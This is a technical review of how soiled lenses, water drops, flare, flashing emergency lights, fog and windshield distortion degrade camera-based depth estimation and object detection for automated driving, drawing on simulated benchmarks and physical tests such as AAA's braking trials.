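RA-Depth and MonoViT are almost equally accurate on clean images, but blur and warping raise MonoViT's error by two thirds and triple RA-Depth's. An error of 0.29 could mean that distances are off by 22% on average and that the estimates for 36% of pixels differ from the true distance by more than a factor of 1.25. Across the benchmark, Kong and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images correlated weakly or even negatively with robustness. They suspect that designers have been fitting their networks too closely to clean test sets.

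Robustness to one kind of bad image also predicts little about robustness to another. DIFFNet is almost as robust to weather as MonoViT but far less robust to blur. Larger input images made MonoDepth2 slightly better on clean scenes and clearly worse on blurred ones, whereas MonoViT improved on both. Perhaps MonoDepth2 relies more on fine texture with more pixels, and blur removes that texture first, but that is a guess.

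The scoring may also miss errors in overall distance, which matter a great deal for braking. The 32 outdoor networks learned depth without distance measurements, many of them from single-camera video alone, which leaves the overall scale unknown. Before scoring such a network, researchers usually rescale each depth map so that its median matches the true one. With this rescaling, a smear that made the entire scene seem 20% farther away would not change the score. If the networks were scored this way, the errors in the table would measure how much blur distorts the shape of a scene but leave out any error in its scale.

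All these networks date from 2023 or earlier, and the outdoor ones were trained to estimate depth on KITTI alone. Networks with broader training, like DPT's, may respond differently.

### Soiled cameras and 3D detection

Researchers have run similar tests on nuScenes for 3D detection. RoboBEV, a 2023 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, covers fog, snow, low light and motion blur. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* that accuracy fell sharply on this benchmark, by amounts that varied with the detector's design. They wanted to know what happens when the lens itself is dirty, as opposed to conditions outside the camera such as fog, snow and darkness.

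The detector tested, BEVFusion, can use cameras, lidar or both. Its camera branch extracts features from each image. For each feature, it predicts probabilities for a series of distances, spreads the feature along its line of sight in those proportions, and flattens the result onto a map of the ground. The camera branch therefore estimates monocular depth itself, and a blurred patch could lead it to put a feature at the wrong distance or smear it over several.

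To simulate dirt, the researchers blurred nuScenes images inside outlines of real soiling from WoodScape, a public set of fisheye driving images. They did not retrain the detector.

| Sensors | mAP, clean | mAP, soiled cameras | NDS, clean | NDS, soiled cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 35.6 | 20.9 | 41.2 | 32.1 |
| Cameras and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 | 71.4 | 70.0 |

With cameras only, soiling cut mAP by 14.7 points, or 41%, and NDS by 9.1 points. Because mAP makes up half of NDS, its fall accounts for 7.35 of those 9.1 points. The other 1.75 points come from larger errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes among the objects that the detector still matched. So the detector placed the objects it still matched, those within 2 m of their true position, nearly as well as before. Most of the loss came from objects that it missed or placed too far from their true position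 to count. These scores cannot separate the two, but Kumar and colleagues saw both in the example images, mainly among distant objects, which fits the geometry. If distant objects dropped out first, the remaining ones were easier to place, so the position errors may understate the effect of soiling.

When the cameras were combined with lidar, soiling them lowered mAP by 2.8 points. Lidar alone reached 64.7. Clean cameras added 3.8 points to that and soiled cameras added 1.0, so soiling removed about three quarters of the cameras' contribution. The overall drop was small because the system relied mainly on lidar, so a car without lidar would not have the same protection.

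There are two reasons to think this test is harsher than ordinary dirt. The masks went onto every camera image, whereas mud often covers one lens and spares the others. And the published blending formula may create edges that a film of dirt would not. With a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the soiled area and 0 outside, and a Gaussian blur $G_\sigma$, the formula is

$$I' = I\,(1-M) + G_\sigma * (I\,M)$$

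On an evenly lit wall of brightness 100, the blur just inside the edge of the soiled area mixes the wall with the zeros beyond the mask and gives about 50. Just outside the edge, the formula adds the same 50 to the untouched wall and gives 150. Brightness therefore jumps threefold at the edge, where a real film would fade out gradually. According to a caption in the same paper, the researchers smoothed the mask first, which would largely remove the jump, so the actual test images may not have it. The study also used only one type of soiling at one strength, so it doesn't show how results change from light to heavy dirt.

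### Four kinds of artificial dirt

Occluded nuScenes, a dataset that Kumar and colleagues released in 2025, contains versions of all the nuScenes camera images with four kinds of degradation. To measure how much each kind changes the images, the researchers compared 5,000 random images per camera with the originals using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when two images are identical.

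| Degradation | How the software draws it | Average fall in SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | Patches scattered over a 10 × 10 grid, stronger where the scene is bright | 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at three severities |
| Water blur | The whole image blurred in one direction, then a layer of droplets on top | 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45 at three severities |
| Scratches | Pictures of scratches blended over the scene | 0.34 |
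| Soiling patterns | Blur inside WoodScape outlines | 0.074 |

The severity levels degrade the image in uneven steps. For water blur, severity depends only on the opacity of the added layer, which is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. For dirt, it depends on opacity over the same range and on the density of the patches. The first two levels of water blur are nearly identical in SSIM, probably because the directional blur is present at every level and only the droplets get stronger. Heavy dirt lowers SSIM by 0.88 and leaves almost none of the original structure, so it is unsurprising that a detector fails on these images.

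The dirt formula is also a simplification. It adds the patches to the pixel values and clips the result to the range from black to white. Dirt that blocks light instead multiplies each pixel value by a number below one, so it darkens a bright sky more than a dark road. Real dirt both blocks and scatters light, in proportions that depend on the sun's position, which the formula does not include.

Kumar and colleagues report one 3D detection result on this dataset, in which BEVFusion's mAP fell from 56.6 to 48.6, a loss of 14%. They do not state which kind of degradation they used, how severe it was or which sensors the detector had. The clean score matches none of those in the other BEVFusion study (35.6 for cameras, 64.7 for lidar, 68.5 for both), so the two results can't be compared. They also tested two networks that mark areas on the ground map instead of drawing boxes. The one that marks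 vehicles lost 28% of its score, and the one that marks features of the road map lost 15%. The dataset could be used to measure mAP for each kind of dirt at each severity, but these three figures are not broken down that way.

Comparing the two studies suggests that SSIM is a poor guide to how much an artifact harms detection. The WoodScape soiling changed the images least, lowering SSIM by 0.074, yet soiling from the same outlines reduced the camera-only detector's mAP by 41%. The blur in the detection study may have been stronger than the average in the dataset, which mixes four blur sizes. Still, a person looking quickly through the images would probably not have identified the soiling patterns as the most harmful.

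### Mud on rendered streets, and degraded video

*Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination*, an April 2026 study from Széchenyi István University in Hungary, measures 2D detection as the amount of mud increases step by step. It does not estimate distances or 3D boxes.

Its street images were rendered in aiSim, a commercial driving simulator. The researchers produced 7,288 clean images of six scenes and ten muddy versions of each. They then tested six families of 2D detectors trained on ordinary photographs, without any further training, and scored them only on pedestrians and vehicles. Their robustness index is 1 minus the average relative loss in four detection scores, so an index of 1 means that mud made no difference.

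The smallest version of each detector generally lost the most. Medium-sized versions were nearly as robust as the largest, and the YOLO11 family did best at almost every level of mud. For all families, robustness declined as the mud spread, but not steadily. It dipped noticeably at around 12% coverage, which sent the researchers looking for another cause. They gave each muddy pixel a weight that falls with its distance from the image centre:

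$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_c)^2+(y-y_c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $(x_c, y_c)$ is the centre and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. Adding up the weights of the muddy pixels and dividing by the total weight of the image gives an index of how much mud sits in the middle. The study concludes that mud near the centre hurts detection more than the total coverage alone would suggest.

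That makes sense for a forward camera, because distant traffic appears near the horizon, close to the centre of the image, and is small enough for a modest patch to hide. A few missing pixels also cause the largest errors in estimated distance for these objects.

Coverage figures such as the "12%" give the share of pixels that changed visibly, which only approximates the share of the lens under mud. The researchers could not see how the simulator generates its mud, so they counted a pixel as muddy when its brightness differed from the clean image by more than a threshold. Grey-brown mud over a grey road could fall below the threshold, while the same mud over a white van would count. Also, 60% of the images come from a single residential neighbourhood, once dry and once in rain.

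Manufacturing can also leave blemishes in a camera. Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024) studied how these affect object detectors in *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*. The Hungarian study cites their work as evidence that faults in the camera module itself can reduce detection performance.

Video could show whether errors last from frame to frame, which single images cannot. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides ten clips from a camera mounted inside a car in Michigan, each 128 frames (4.3 seconds) long. It applies 12 corruptions to each clip at five severities, producing 600 degraded clips. The corruptions include defocus blur, glare or flare, and lens occlusion by droplets or debris. Every degraded frame matches its clean original pixel by pixel in alignment.

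DRIVE-C has no lidar, measured distances or labelled boxes, so it is not enough on its own to calculate a true depth error or a detector's average precision. Aher's experiments instead test a network that rates camera health from 0 to 1. The reference rating comes from the severity setting and a weight for each corruption, so it falls by construction as severity rises. The network's ratings matched the reference moderately well for glare and lens occlusion but hardly at all for defocus, where the correlation was 0.12.

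Researchers could still use the clips to study depth estimation by running a depth network on the clean and degraded versions and measuring how far each car's estimated position shifts. He and colleagues make a similar comparison when they subtract the clean error in their scratch experiments. The 4.3-second clips would also show whether the shift persists or flickers. Aher lists depth predictors among the intended uses but reports no such measurement.

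### Flare pasted onto road scenes

A group at Ghent University and imec, a Belgian research centre, has carried out two studies of flare. Both measure 2D detection.

For *Lens Flare-Aware Detector in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Ma and Aelterman added flares to 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of American dashcam footage. In daytime images, they placed one sun flare from Wu and colleagues on the brightest part. In night images, they located the lamps and put flares from Flare7K on up to six of them. They then rated the flare on each detected object by the average squared difference between the object's pixels with and without flare.

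The researchers adjusted the detector's confidence scores to account for flare, since a score of 0.4 may not be equally reliable in a clear part of the image and inside a flare. For cars, the correction raised average precision by about 0.1 percentage points over all detections and by up to 1.5 points among those with very severe flare. The researchers assembled a new sample for each level of flare, so the differences in average precision between levels do not measure how much flare harms detection. Average precision even rose slightly at the most severe level, because most detections there were false and had low confidence, which made them easy to reject.

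Ma, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving*, rebuilt the method with learned components. They again pasted flares onto the 10,000 images, this time at random positions, with one flare per daytime image and up to six per nighttime image. Some of the flare patterns came from real photographs. They did this six times per image with different flares, producing 60,000 test images. The main detector was YOLOv5m, a widely used 2D detector trained on BDD100K without added flare.

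The correction works in three steps:

1. The detector proposes boxes, each with a confidence score $a$.
2. A second network looks at each box and estimates how strongly flare affects it, as a single number $m$.
3. A small third network turns $a$ and $m$ into a new score, which estimates how much likelier this combination is when a road user is present ($H_1$) than when none is ($H_0$):

$$\log\frac{P(a,m\mid H_1)}{P(a,m\mid H_0)}$$

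The researchers first trained a version of the second network that compares each box with the same box in the clean image. A car on the road has no clean image, so they then trained another version to reproduce the first one's estimates from the flared image alone.

| Class | Average precision with flare | Corrected, clean image available | Corrected, flared image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.643 | 0.659 | 0.653 |
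| Trucks | 0.418 | 0.437 | 0.434 |
| Pedestrians | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.452 |
| Bicycles | 0.357 | 0.390 | 0.380 |
| Motorcycles | 0.277 | 0.282 | 0.281 |
| Traffic lights | 0.519 | 0.543 | 0.540 |

The gains are small but consistent. If the detector operates at a point where 70% of its reports are correct, the version that needs no clean image finds an extra 1.2% of the cars. The correction can rescue a car that the detector noticed and scored too low. It cannot bring back one for which the detector proposed no box at all, as Ma, Willems and colleagues acknowledge. (Software that removes flare from the image first gained more on these tests, partly because it had trained on many of the same flares, but it sometimes erased traffic lights.)

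One comparison in the study suggests that the size of a change in the image is a poor measure of its harm. Estimating the effect of flare from plain pixel differences gave an average precision for cars of at most 0.648, compared with 0.659 using features trained for the task. Moving a flare within the same scene could also change the detector's scores considerably.

The study does not report YOLOv5m's score on the same images without the added flare, so it does not directly show how much flare reduced precision. Four newer detectors, trained on other photographs, scored between 0.456 and 0.468 for cars on the flared images and between 0.657 and 0.679 on 10,000 original BDD100K images, few of which contain flare. A gap of about 0.2 would be a severe loss, but it is weak evidence of flare's effect because the two sets contain different images, and Ma, Willems and colleagues do not present it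 as a measurement of that effect.

On the original images, the correction raised one detector's score from 0.679 to 0.705, a large gain for a set with so little flare. Some of the gain may come from adapting the scores to BDD100K in general rather than from recognising flare.

Neither flare study estimates distance, and RoboDepth has no flare among its corruptions, so none of these tests measures the depth error from ordinary flare. The 2D results can't substitute for that measurement, because a box can count as correct in 2D and still give a badly wrong distance. Both studies accept a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. In the earlier example, a car at 80 m is 22.5 pixels tall. If flare hides its lowest 5 pixels, the remaining box still has an overlap of 78% and counts as correct, but the height formula would place the car at 103 m, an error of +29%.

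### Training on degraded images

An obvious remedy is to train on images degraded by the same software that degrades the test images. Volk, Müller and colleagues searched automatically for rain conditions in which a 2D detector failed, then trained it on synthetic rain that included drops on the windshield. On real rain images, the resulting detector did better than detectors trained with random pixel noise.

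Testing on real rain was the right choice, because a network trained on artificial dirt can learn to recognise how the software draws dirt and then score too well on a test made with the same software. The flare-removal software in the Ghent study had this advantage. It raised average precision for cars from 0.641 to 0.680, but Ma, Willems and colleagues think the flares shared between training and testing inflated the figure, and they show examples of realistic flare that the software failed to remove. An improvement on simulated dirt therefore needs a second test on a dirty lens before anyone can rely on it.

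### What the simulations can establish

The most common complaint about such tests is that the overlays are not physically realistic. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the overlays in their dataset approximate real degradation without fully reproducing it. The blending formulas above are examples of such approximations. Real flare and dirt also change the light before the camera sets its exposure, clips the brightest areas and compresses the file, while all overlays on finished photographs are added too late to affect these steps. A camera facing the sun may lower its exposure and darken the whole road, but an overlay leaves the road as well exposed as it was. The 2026 flare study also places flares at random positions, so a sun flare can appear where there is no sun.

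Some of these simplifications understate the effect and others overstate it. Missing exposure changes probably make the simulated flare too mild, while a hard edge around a patch of dirt makes the simulated dirt too strong. The simulated losses are therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit.

Severity levels also don't measure how often a car meets conditions that severe, and an average over five levels gives each the same weight. Suppose that blur as bad as RoboDepth's average were present for 2% of driving time. MonoDepth2's average error over all driving would then be $0.98 \times 0.119 + 0.02 \times 0.204$, or about 0.121, barely above the 0.119 on clean images. The 2% is invented, and the benchmarks contain no real frequency to replace it, so a large fall in a benchmark score may correspond to a rare condition or to one that occurs every winter morning.

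Averages also hide individual errors. If one image in a hundred has the error from the earlier example, a single car placed 30% too far away, the mean relative error for the whole test set rises by 0.00003, which disappears when researchers round to three decimals. None of the studies above reports how many objects were placed, say, more than 20% too far away, although KITTI and nuScenes contain the distances needed to count them.

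Most of these tests also add only one type of defect at a time, although a car can have an old windshield and a dirty camera together. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors* identifies 30 sources of disturbance in vehicle cameras. The study simulated an obstructed lens and a distorting windshield, alone and together, and found that the combined loss in detection was not the sum of the two separate losses.

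Simulation is useful because it pairs each degraded image with a clean version of the same image. A photograph taken through a dirty lens nearly always differs from clean ones in other ways too, such as the weather, the road or the time of day, and any of these could explain a worse result. In the flare study's indirect comparison, for example, there is no way to tell how much of the 0.2 gap in average precision was caused by flare. Kumar and colleagues add that nuScenes contains too few cases of severe soiling to study directly. With an overlay, researchers can repeat the test exactly, change one setting and know what caused the difference. Kong and colleagues also used four real driving datasets, some with fog and bad weather, to check how faithful their simulated corruptions are.

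Pairing establishes that the overlay caused the error, but not that real dirt would cause the same error. That depends on how closely the overlay resembles dirt. The ranking of networks may not carry over to real dirt either, because it seems to change with the type of degradation. DIFFNet nearly matches the best networks in simulated weather but is among the weaker ones under blur.

The best-supported finding is that networks that do well on clean images can lose a large part of their accuracy when software blurs or covers part of the view. The loss varies widely between designs with similar scores on clean images. For 3D detection from cameras, mAP fell by about two fifths in the one study that isolates lens soiling. Experiments with real dirt and glass are needed to measure how many metres a smear would add to the estimated distance of a car.

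## Real dirt, water and bright lights in front of cameras

Physical tests put real water, dirt or light between the scene and the sensor, so researchers don't have to simulate the blur, the scattering or the camera's exposure. A clean reference is harder to get, because a lens can't be wet and dry at once. Researchers have either filmed a scene through two lenses simultaneously or repeated it with and without the disturbance. Most of them measured something other than distance.

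### One wet lens and one dry lens

For *I Can See Clearly Now*, Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019) mounted two cameras on a vehicle with their lenses 29 mm apart and placed a chamber with clear acrylic walls in front of them. A nozzle sprayed water into one half of the chamber while the other half stayed dry. The drops were 1 to 8 mm across, and the researchers could tilt the chamber like a windshield or move it to change how blurred the drops looked. They collected about 50,000 image pairs while driving in and around Oxford, selected 4,818 pairs for training and testing, and labelled the road markings in 500 of the test images.

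These drops are large compared with the lens. A lens with a 4.5 mm focal length at f/1.4 has an aperture about 3.2 mm wide. By the earlier formula for specks, a 1 mm drop covers at most 10% of that aperture, and an 8 mm drop can cover all of it.

The test task was to find the pixels in road markings. Porav and colleagues also drew artificial drops on the dry images from the same drives, which allows a direct comparison of real and simulated water. In the table, precision is the share of reported marking pixels that are correct, and recall is the share of true marking pixels that the network finds. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between reported and true markings divided by the total area they cover together.

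| Images | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry lens | 0.627 | 0.918 | 0.594 |
| Real drops | 0.512 | 0.628 | 0.396 |
| Drawn drops | 0.364 | 0.595 | 0.287 |

Real water drops cut IoU by a third, and drawn drops cut it by half. Recall fell by similar amounts, so real and drawn drops hid about the same share of the markings. The difference in IoU came mainly from precision, which fell by 18% with real drops and 42% with drawn ones. The network produced many more false detections of markings with drawn drops.

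The drawing method may explain some of this. It treats each drop as a small lens, so the pixel at $(u, v)$ shows the scene at

$$(x_r, y_r) = (u + RB,\; v + GB)$$

where $R$ and $G$ encode the direction in which the drop bends light and $B$ its thickness. The formula has no term for the blur of a real drop, and edges that are too crisp could plausibly pass for paint. The drawn drops may also have covered more of the image than the real ones, so the gap is not purely a measure of realism.

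Retraining the network with rainy images added recovered about four fifths of the IoU lost to drawn drops, raising it from 0.287 to 0.541. With real drops, it recovered only about one fifth of the loss, raising IoU from 0.396 to 0.434. Testing only on drawn drops would therefore have made the problem seem nearly solved.

Structural similarity (SSIM) was again a poor guide to harm. The real wet images had an average SSIM of 0.557 with their dry partners, and the drawn ones had 0.613. The real drops therefore changed the images more, but they did less damage. Part of the difference between the real wet and dry images comes from the two lenses' slightly different viewpoints. Wet conditions also vary widely. Porav and colleagues calculated an average SSIM of 0.852 for an earlier collection, in which other researchers photographed still scenes with and without a wet pane of glass.

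The experiment did not measure distance, although its image pairs would suit such a test. With the example camera's focal length of 1,200 pixels, a 29 mm gap between lenses shifts an object 40 m away by less than one pixel. If a depth network processed both images of a pair, most of the difference between its two distance estimates for the same car would therefore come from the water.

Water drops could also cause errors in networks that infer distance from motion between frames. Porav and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the image inside a drop moves at roughly a twentieth to a thirtieth of the speed of the scene around it. Distant objects also move slowly across the image when a car drives past them, so such a network might place the contents of a drop much too far away. This is a guess from geometry, and tests that draw fixed drops on single images could not reveal such an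 error.

In *Learned split-spectrum metalens for obstruction-free broadband imaging in the visible*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) built three flat lenses, one of which keeps distant scenes sharp while strongly blurring anything about 45 mm away, such as dirt on a cover glass. On obstructed street scenes, a segmentation network reached a mean IoU of 0.670 with this lens and about 0.46 with the other two. The study compared lens designs rather than comparing clean glass with dirty glass, and it did not involve depth estimation.

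### Simulated rain and insects on production cars

*Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), by the American motoring organisation AAA, measured how whole cars behaved. AAA drove four 2020 models on closed streets at a California speedway, in daylight but never with a low sun.

To simulate rain, AAA sprayed one litre of water a minute over the entire windshield through a nozzle, with the wipers at a middle speed. The asphalt was dry and, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International, the spray did not reach the pavement or tyres, so poor grip cannot explain the results. AAA also kept the water off the cars' radar sensors. To simulate dirt, the testers dipped a six-inch square stamp with a random pattern of spots into a mixture of dirt and insect particles and pressed it onto the glass in front of the camera.

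In the braking tests, each car approached a soft dummy car at 25 or 35 mph (40 or 56 km/h) without the driver intervening. AAA planned four runs for each car, speed and condition, starting with clean runs as the reference. It left out the Volkswagen Tiguan's braking results after learning that the car brakes using radar alone. The table shows how many of the remaining runs ended in a collision.

| Car and speed | Clean | Simulated rain | Stamped dirt |
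|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4, 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Buick Enclave, 35 mph | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe, 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4, 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

AAA reports that the collision rate at 25 mph was 17% in rain and 0% in clean conditions, and at 35 mph it was 33% in rain and 17% in clean conditions. The 25 mph rate in rain is 2 collisions out of 12 planned runs, but the testers stopped the Toyota's runs at that speed after two collisions to protect the car. Over the 10 runs they drove, the rate is 20%.

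The difference between these averages depends largely on one car, the Toyota. The Buick and the Hyundai together had one collision in 16 rainy runs and two in 16 clean runs, so there is no sign that rain affected them. The Toyota had five in six rainy runs and none in eight clean ones. If rain made no difference, the chance of all five collisions falling among the rainy runs would be 6 in 2,002, or 0.3%. Choosing the worst of three cars after seeing the results raises that to about 1%, which is still hard to attribute to luck.

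The cause of the Toyota's failures is less clear. On average, in clean runs at 25 mph, it warned the driver 23 m from the dummy and began braking at 17.6 m. In the first rainy run, it warned and began braking at almost exactly these distances, yet hit the dummy at 11.7 mph (19 km/h). In the second, it warned at the usual distance but began braking only 7.2 m from the dummy. Before the worst collision, at 22.1 mph (36 km/h) in a 35 mph run, it also warned and began braking at ordinary distances.

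A car that consistently overestimated the distance would tend to warn late, which the Toyota didn't do in these three runs. The pattern fits better with braking that weakened or paused after it began, perhaps because water made the camera briefly lose the dummy. Or perhaps the radar, which was dry, triggered the warnings, but the software required the camera to detect the dummy too before braking fully. AAA recorded the warnings and the car's movements but not what the software detected, so this is speculation. At 35 mph in clean conditions, the Toyota stopped only 19 cm short of the dummy on average, so a tiny loss of performance could explain its two slow collisions at that speed, but not the one at 22.1 mph.

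None of the 24 runs with stamped dirt ended in a collision. If the runs were independent, that result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 12%. AAA describes its dirt and rain as moderate and did not test denser dirt patterns. In the run-by-run figures at 35 mph, the Hyundai started braking about 1.9 m later with dirt than without, but the summary table reverses the two averages. With or without dirt, it stopped about 1.6 m short.

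Rain had a broader effect on steering. AAA tested lane keeping at 45 mph (72 km/h) with all four cars, running each four times in simulated rain. The cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of those 16 runs. The Tiguan, which brakes by radar and so provided no camera data in the braking tests, left the lane in all four rainy runs. The Toyota left it in two, but it also did so in one clean run. Stamped dirt caused only minor differences overall.

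In the tables of AAA's report, "detection distance" is the true distance to the dummy when the car gave a warning, as measured by separate equipment. It isn't the car software's estimate of that distance, so the tests show whether the car stopped but not how accurately it estimated depth.

### Fog and rain in a weather chamber

In *A Multi-Modal Benchmark for Long-Range Depth Evaluation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (IROS 2025), Walz, Ramazzina and colleagues measured depth at distances up to 200 m. They parked a test vehicle in a 200 m long weather chamber in Japan and arranged cars, mannequins and lost cargo in front of it. A survey-grade laser scanner measured the true distances in clear air. The researchers then filled the chamber with fog or turned on the sprinklers and recorded the same scenes again, by day and by night, collecting 660 samples in total.

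For the single-camera tests, they used DPT, the depth network that Mortimer and Wünsche had compared with MonoDepth. Before testing, they trained it further on images from the same kinds of sensors, including some from a fog chamber. The table shows its results with a standard colour camera.

| Conditions | Mean error, day | Pixels correct under δ₁, day | Mean error, night | Pixels correct under δ₁, night |
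|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 13.1 m | 57% | 14.2 m | 48% |
| Rain | 22.2 m | 39% | 20.5 m | 29% |
| Fog | 21.7 m | 37% | 26.3 m | 11% |

By day, rain and fog added about 9 m to an average depth error that was already 13 m. That average covers pixels up to 200 m away, so it is a poor guide to the error for a car 20 m ahead. It also ignores the direction of each error, so it doesn't show whether the network placed objects too near or too far. In fog at night, the depth estimate was off by more than a factor of 1.25 for almost nine pixels in ten.

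Changing the camera affected depth error about as much as changing the weather. With a sharper camera that collects more light, DPT's average daytime error was 6.0 m in clear air, 13.9 m in rain and 12.8 m in fog. Its error in fog with this camera was slightly smaller than in clear air with the standard camera. A stereo pair of the standard cameras, using a different network, had errors of 5.1 m in clear air, 8.3 m in rain and 16.0 m in fog.

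Walz and colleagues conclude that rain is generally less harmful than fog, but the two were about equally harmful for the single standard camera by day. They mention fog but not rain in describing the extra training samples, so a lack of rain in those samples could be part of the reason.

These errors cannot stand in for the errors from a dirty lens because fog, unlike a film on the glass, affects distant objects most. Walz and colleagues measure fog by its visibility $V$, the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. At distance $Z$, the remaining share is

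$$0.05^{\,Z/V}$$

In fog with a visibility of 80 m, a car 80 m away keeps 5% of its contrast, but a car 10 m away keeps 69%, so the near scene remains usable. A film on the lens or windshield reduces contrast equally at every distance, so one that left 5% at 80 m would also leave 5% at 10 m. A network trained on foggy images might mistake the haze of a milky film for distance.

Rain in the chamber also differs from a wet lens because it wets the road, and the researchers found that reflections from the wet surface cause errors in single-camera depth estimates. The cameras sat in boxes on the roof, and the researchers do not report whether drops settled on the boxes' windows. If they did, the rain results combine the effects of drops in the air, a shiny road and water on the glass, which cannot be separated.

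### Flashing lights and false depth

Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, filmed cars fitted with emergency lights, first with the lights off and then on. Each recording showed the same car throughout, so the first half served as the reference for the second. They used the front cameras of a Tesla Model 3 and another production car, five aftermarket driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone, with one 60-second recording from each. They then ran four open-source 2D detectors on every frame to find the car.

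In a shorter recording from the Tesla camera, the detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, it fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. One detector gave the car a confidence of 0.98 in a frame without the lights and 0.03 in a frame with them. In a recording from one of the aftermarket cameras, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times per second. A light sensor pointed at the same lamp recorded the same rhythm, which is good evidence that the lamp caused the swings.

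The software loses the car when the detector's confidence falls below a set threshold, so the risk depends on both that threshold and the light pattern. The researchers recorded 14 patterns from two sets of lights. With the blue set, one detector scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames, so even software with a strict threshold would rarely lose it. With the red and blue set, 20% of the same detector's scores were below 0.4.

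Darkness made the problem worse. In ten smartphone recordings of a car 5 m away, made as daylight faded, the same detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in the dark. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still have reported the car. Slower shutter speeds also made its confidence fluctuate more, perhaps because a longer exposure collects more of each flash. The frame rate made no difference.

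Feldman and colleagues added three programs that track objects from frame to frame and found that none compensated for the losses. This result seems less conclusive than it sounds, because the published graphs show the confidence score after tracking. A tracker can keep estimating an object's position through a short gap without raising any detection's score, and a braking system needs that position.

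Collisions between Teslas and parked emergency vehicles motivated the study, but Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector and acknowledge that their results may not explain those crashes. They also did not measure distance, so if a detector finds a car in every second frame, the car's estimated distance in those frames could be accurate or badly wrong.

Flare can create false depth in real hardware, but the evidence comes from stereo cameras and deliberately aimed lights. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that strong light and the flare it produced made two commercial stereo cameras and a drone report obstacles that did not exist. A stereo system calculates distance from the shift of the same feature between two images. Flare is not a feature of the scene, so a distance calculated from it is meaningless. This result can't be used to estimate how often headlights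 or the sun would cause such errors by chance, and it doesn't transfer directly to a single camera, which has no second image to match.

### Comparison with simulated degradation

In both real and simulated tests, covering or brightening part of the view can greatly reduce accuracy, and the loss varies with the system. The same spray affected the Hyundai and the Toyota as differently as the same blur affected some of the depth networks in RoboDepth.

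Simulated soiling cut a camera-only 3D detector's mAP by 41% in the study by Kumar and colleagues, whereas AAA's stamped dirt caused no collisions. Much of this apparent conflict probably comes from the different tasks. AAA's cars had to find one large object straight ahead, and they started braking when it was 12 to 24 m away. The dummy was 1.42 m tall, so at 24 m it would be 71 pixels high in the example camera, and missing 2 of those pixels would add only 0.7 m to its estimated distance. Kumar and colleagues' detector had to find objects of ten classes all around the car, and its visible failures were mainly among distant ones. A system could therefore do badly on nuScenes and still stop for the dummy. The simulated soiling was also on every camera and may have been much heavier than AAA's.

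The water tests allow a fairer comparison, because Porav and colleagues used the same network and the same drives for real and drawn drops. Real water did about two thirds as much damage as drawn water. This supports the suspicion that hard-edged overlays exaggerate the effect of dirt, but one experiment on road markings is not enough to set a correction factor for other tasks. Simulated flare, by contrast, is probably too mild, partly because it leaves out exposure changes. Pulsing may be another reason, since the pulsing emergency lights changed both the colours of the car and the detector's confidence from frame to frame.

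Physical tests have done little to show how many metres of depth error a smear adds. Of the tests described here, none reports 3D boxes, and only the weather chamber provides single-camera depth errors against known distances, with the fog and rain in the air rather than on the lens. Experiments by He and colleagues with scratched camera covers are the exception for depth. The missing experiment on water would need little new equipment, since a rig like the one in Oxford could carry a lidar to record the true distances while one lens is wet and the other dry.

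## Windshield distortion and lens aberrations

A camera behind a windshield sees the road through an extra sheet of glass that is never perfectly even. Research can easily miss the effect of this glass because much of it uses KITTI, which was recorded with a camera on the car's roof. In the doctoral dissertation *Safeguarding AI-based autonomous driving against distribution shifts induced by wavefront aberrations*, Wolf (2025) points out that every windshield has its own pattern of aberrations. Developers usually record training images with a few test cars, whose optics differ slightly from those of the cars they sell. Dominik Wolf, who did this research for Volkswagen, is the first author of nearly all the studies below, so the evidence comes largely from one group.

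### How uneven glass bends light

If the two surfaces of a windshield are parallel, a ray leaves in the same direction as it arrived. Where the thickness changes, the glass acts as a thin wedge and turns the ray slightly. Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023), in *Novel developments of refractive power measurement techniques in the automotive world*, derive the angle of this turn, $\alpha$, for a small wedge angle $\delta$:

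$$\alpha \approx \delta\left(\frac{\sqrt{n^2-\sin^2\varepsilon}}{\cos\varepsilon}-1\right)$$

Here $n$ is the refractive index of the glass, about 1.52, and $\varepsilon$ is the angle between the ray and a line perpendicular to the glass. A ray that hits the glass head-on turns by $0.52\,\delta$. At 60°, a plausible angle for a sloping windshield, it turns by $1.5\,\delta$, nearly three times as much.

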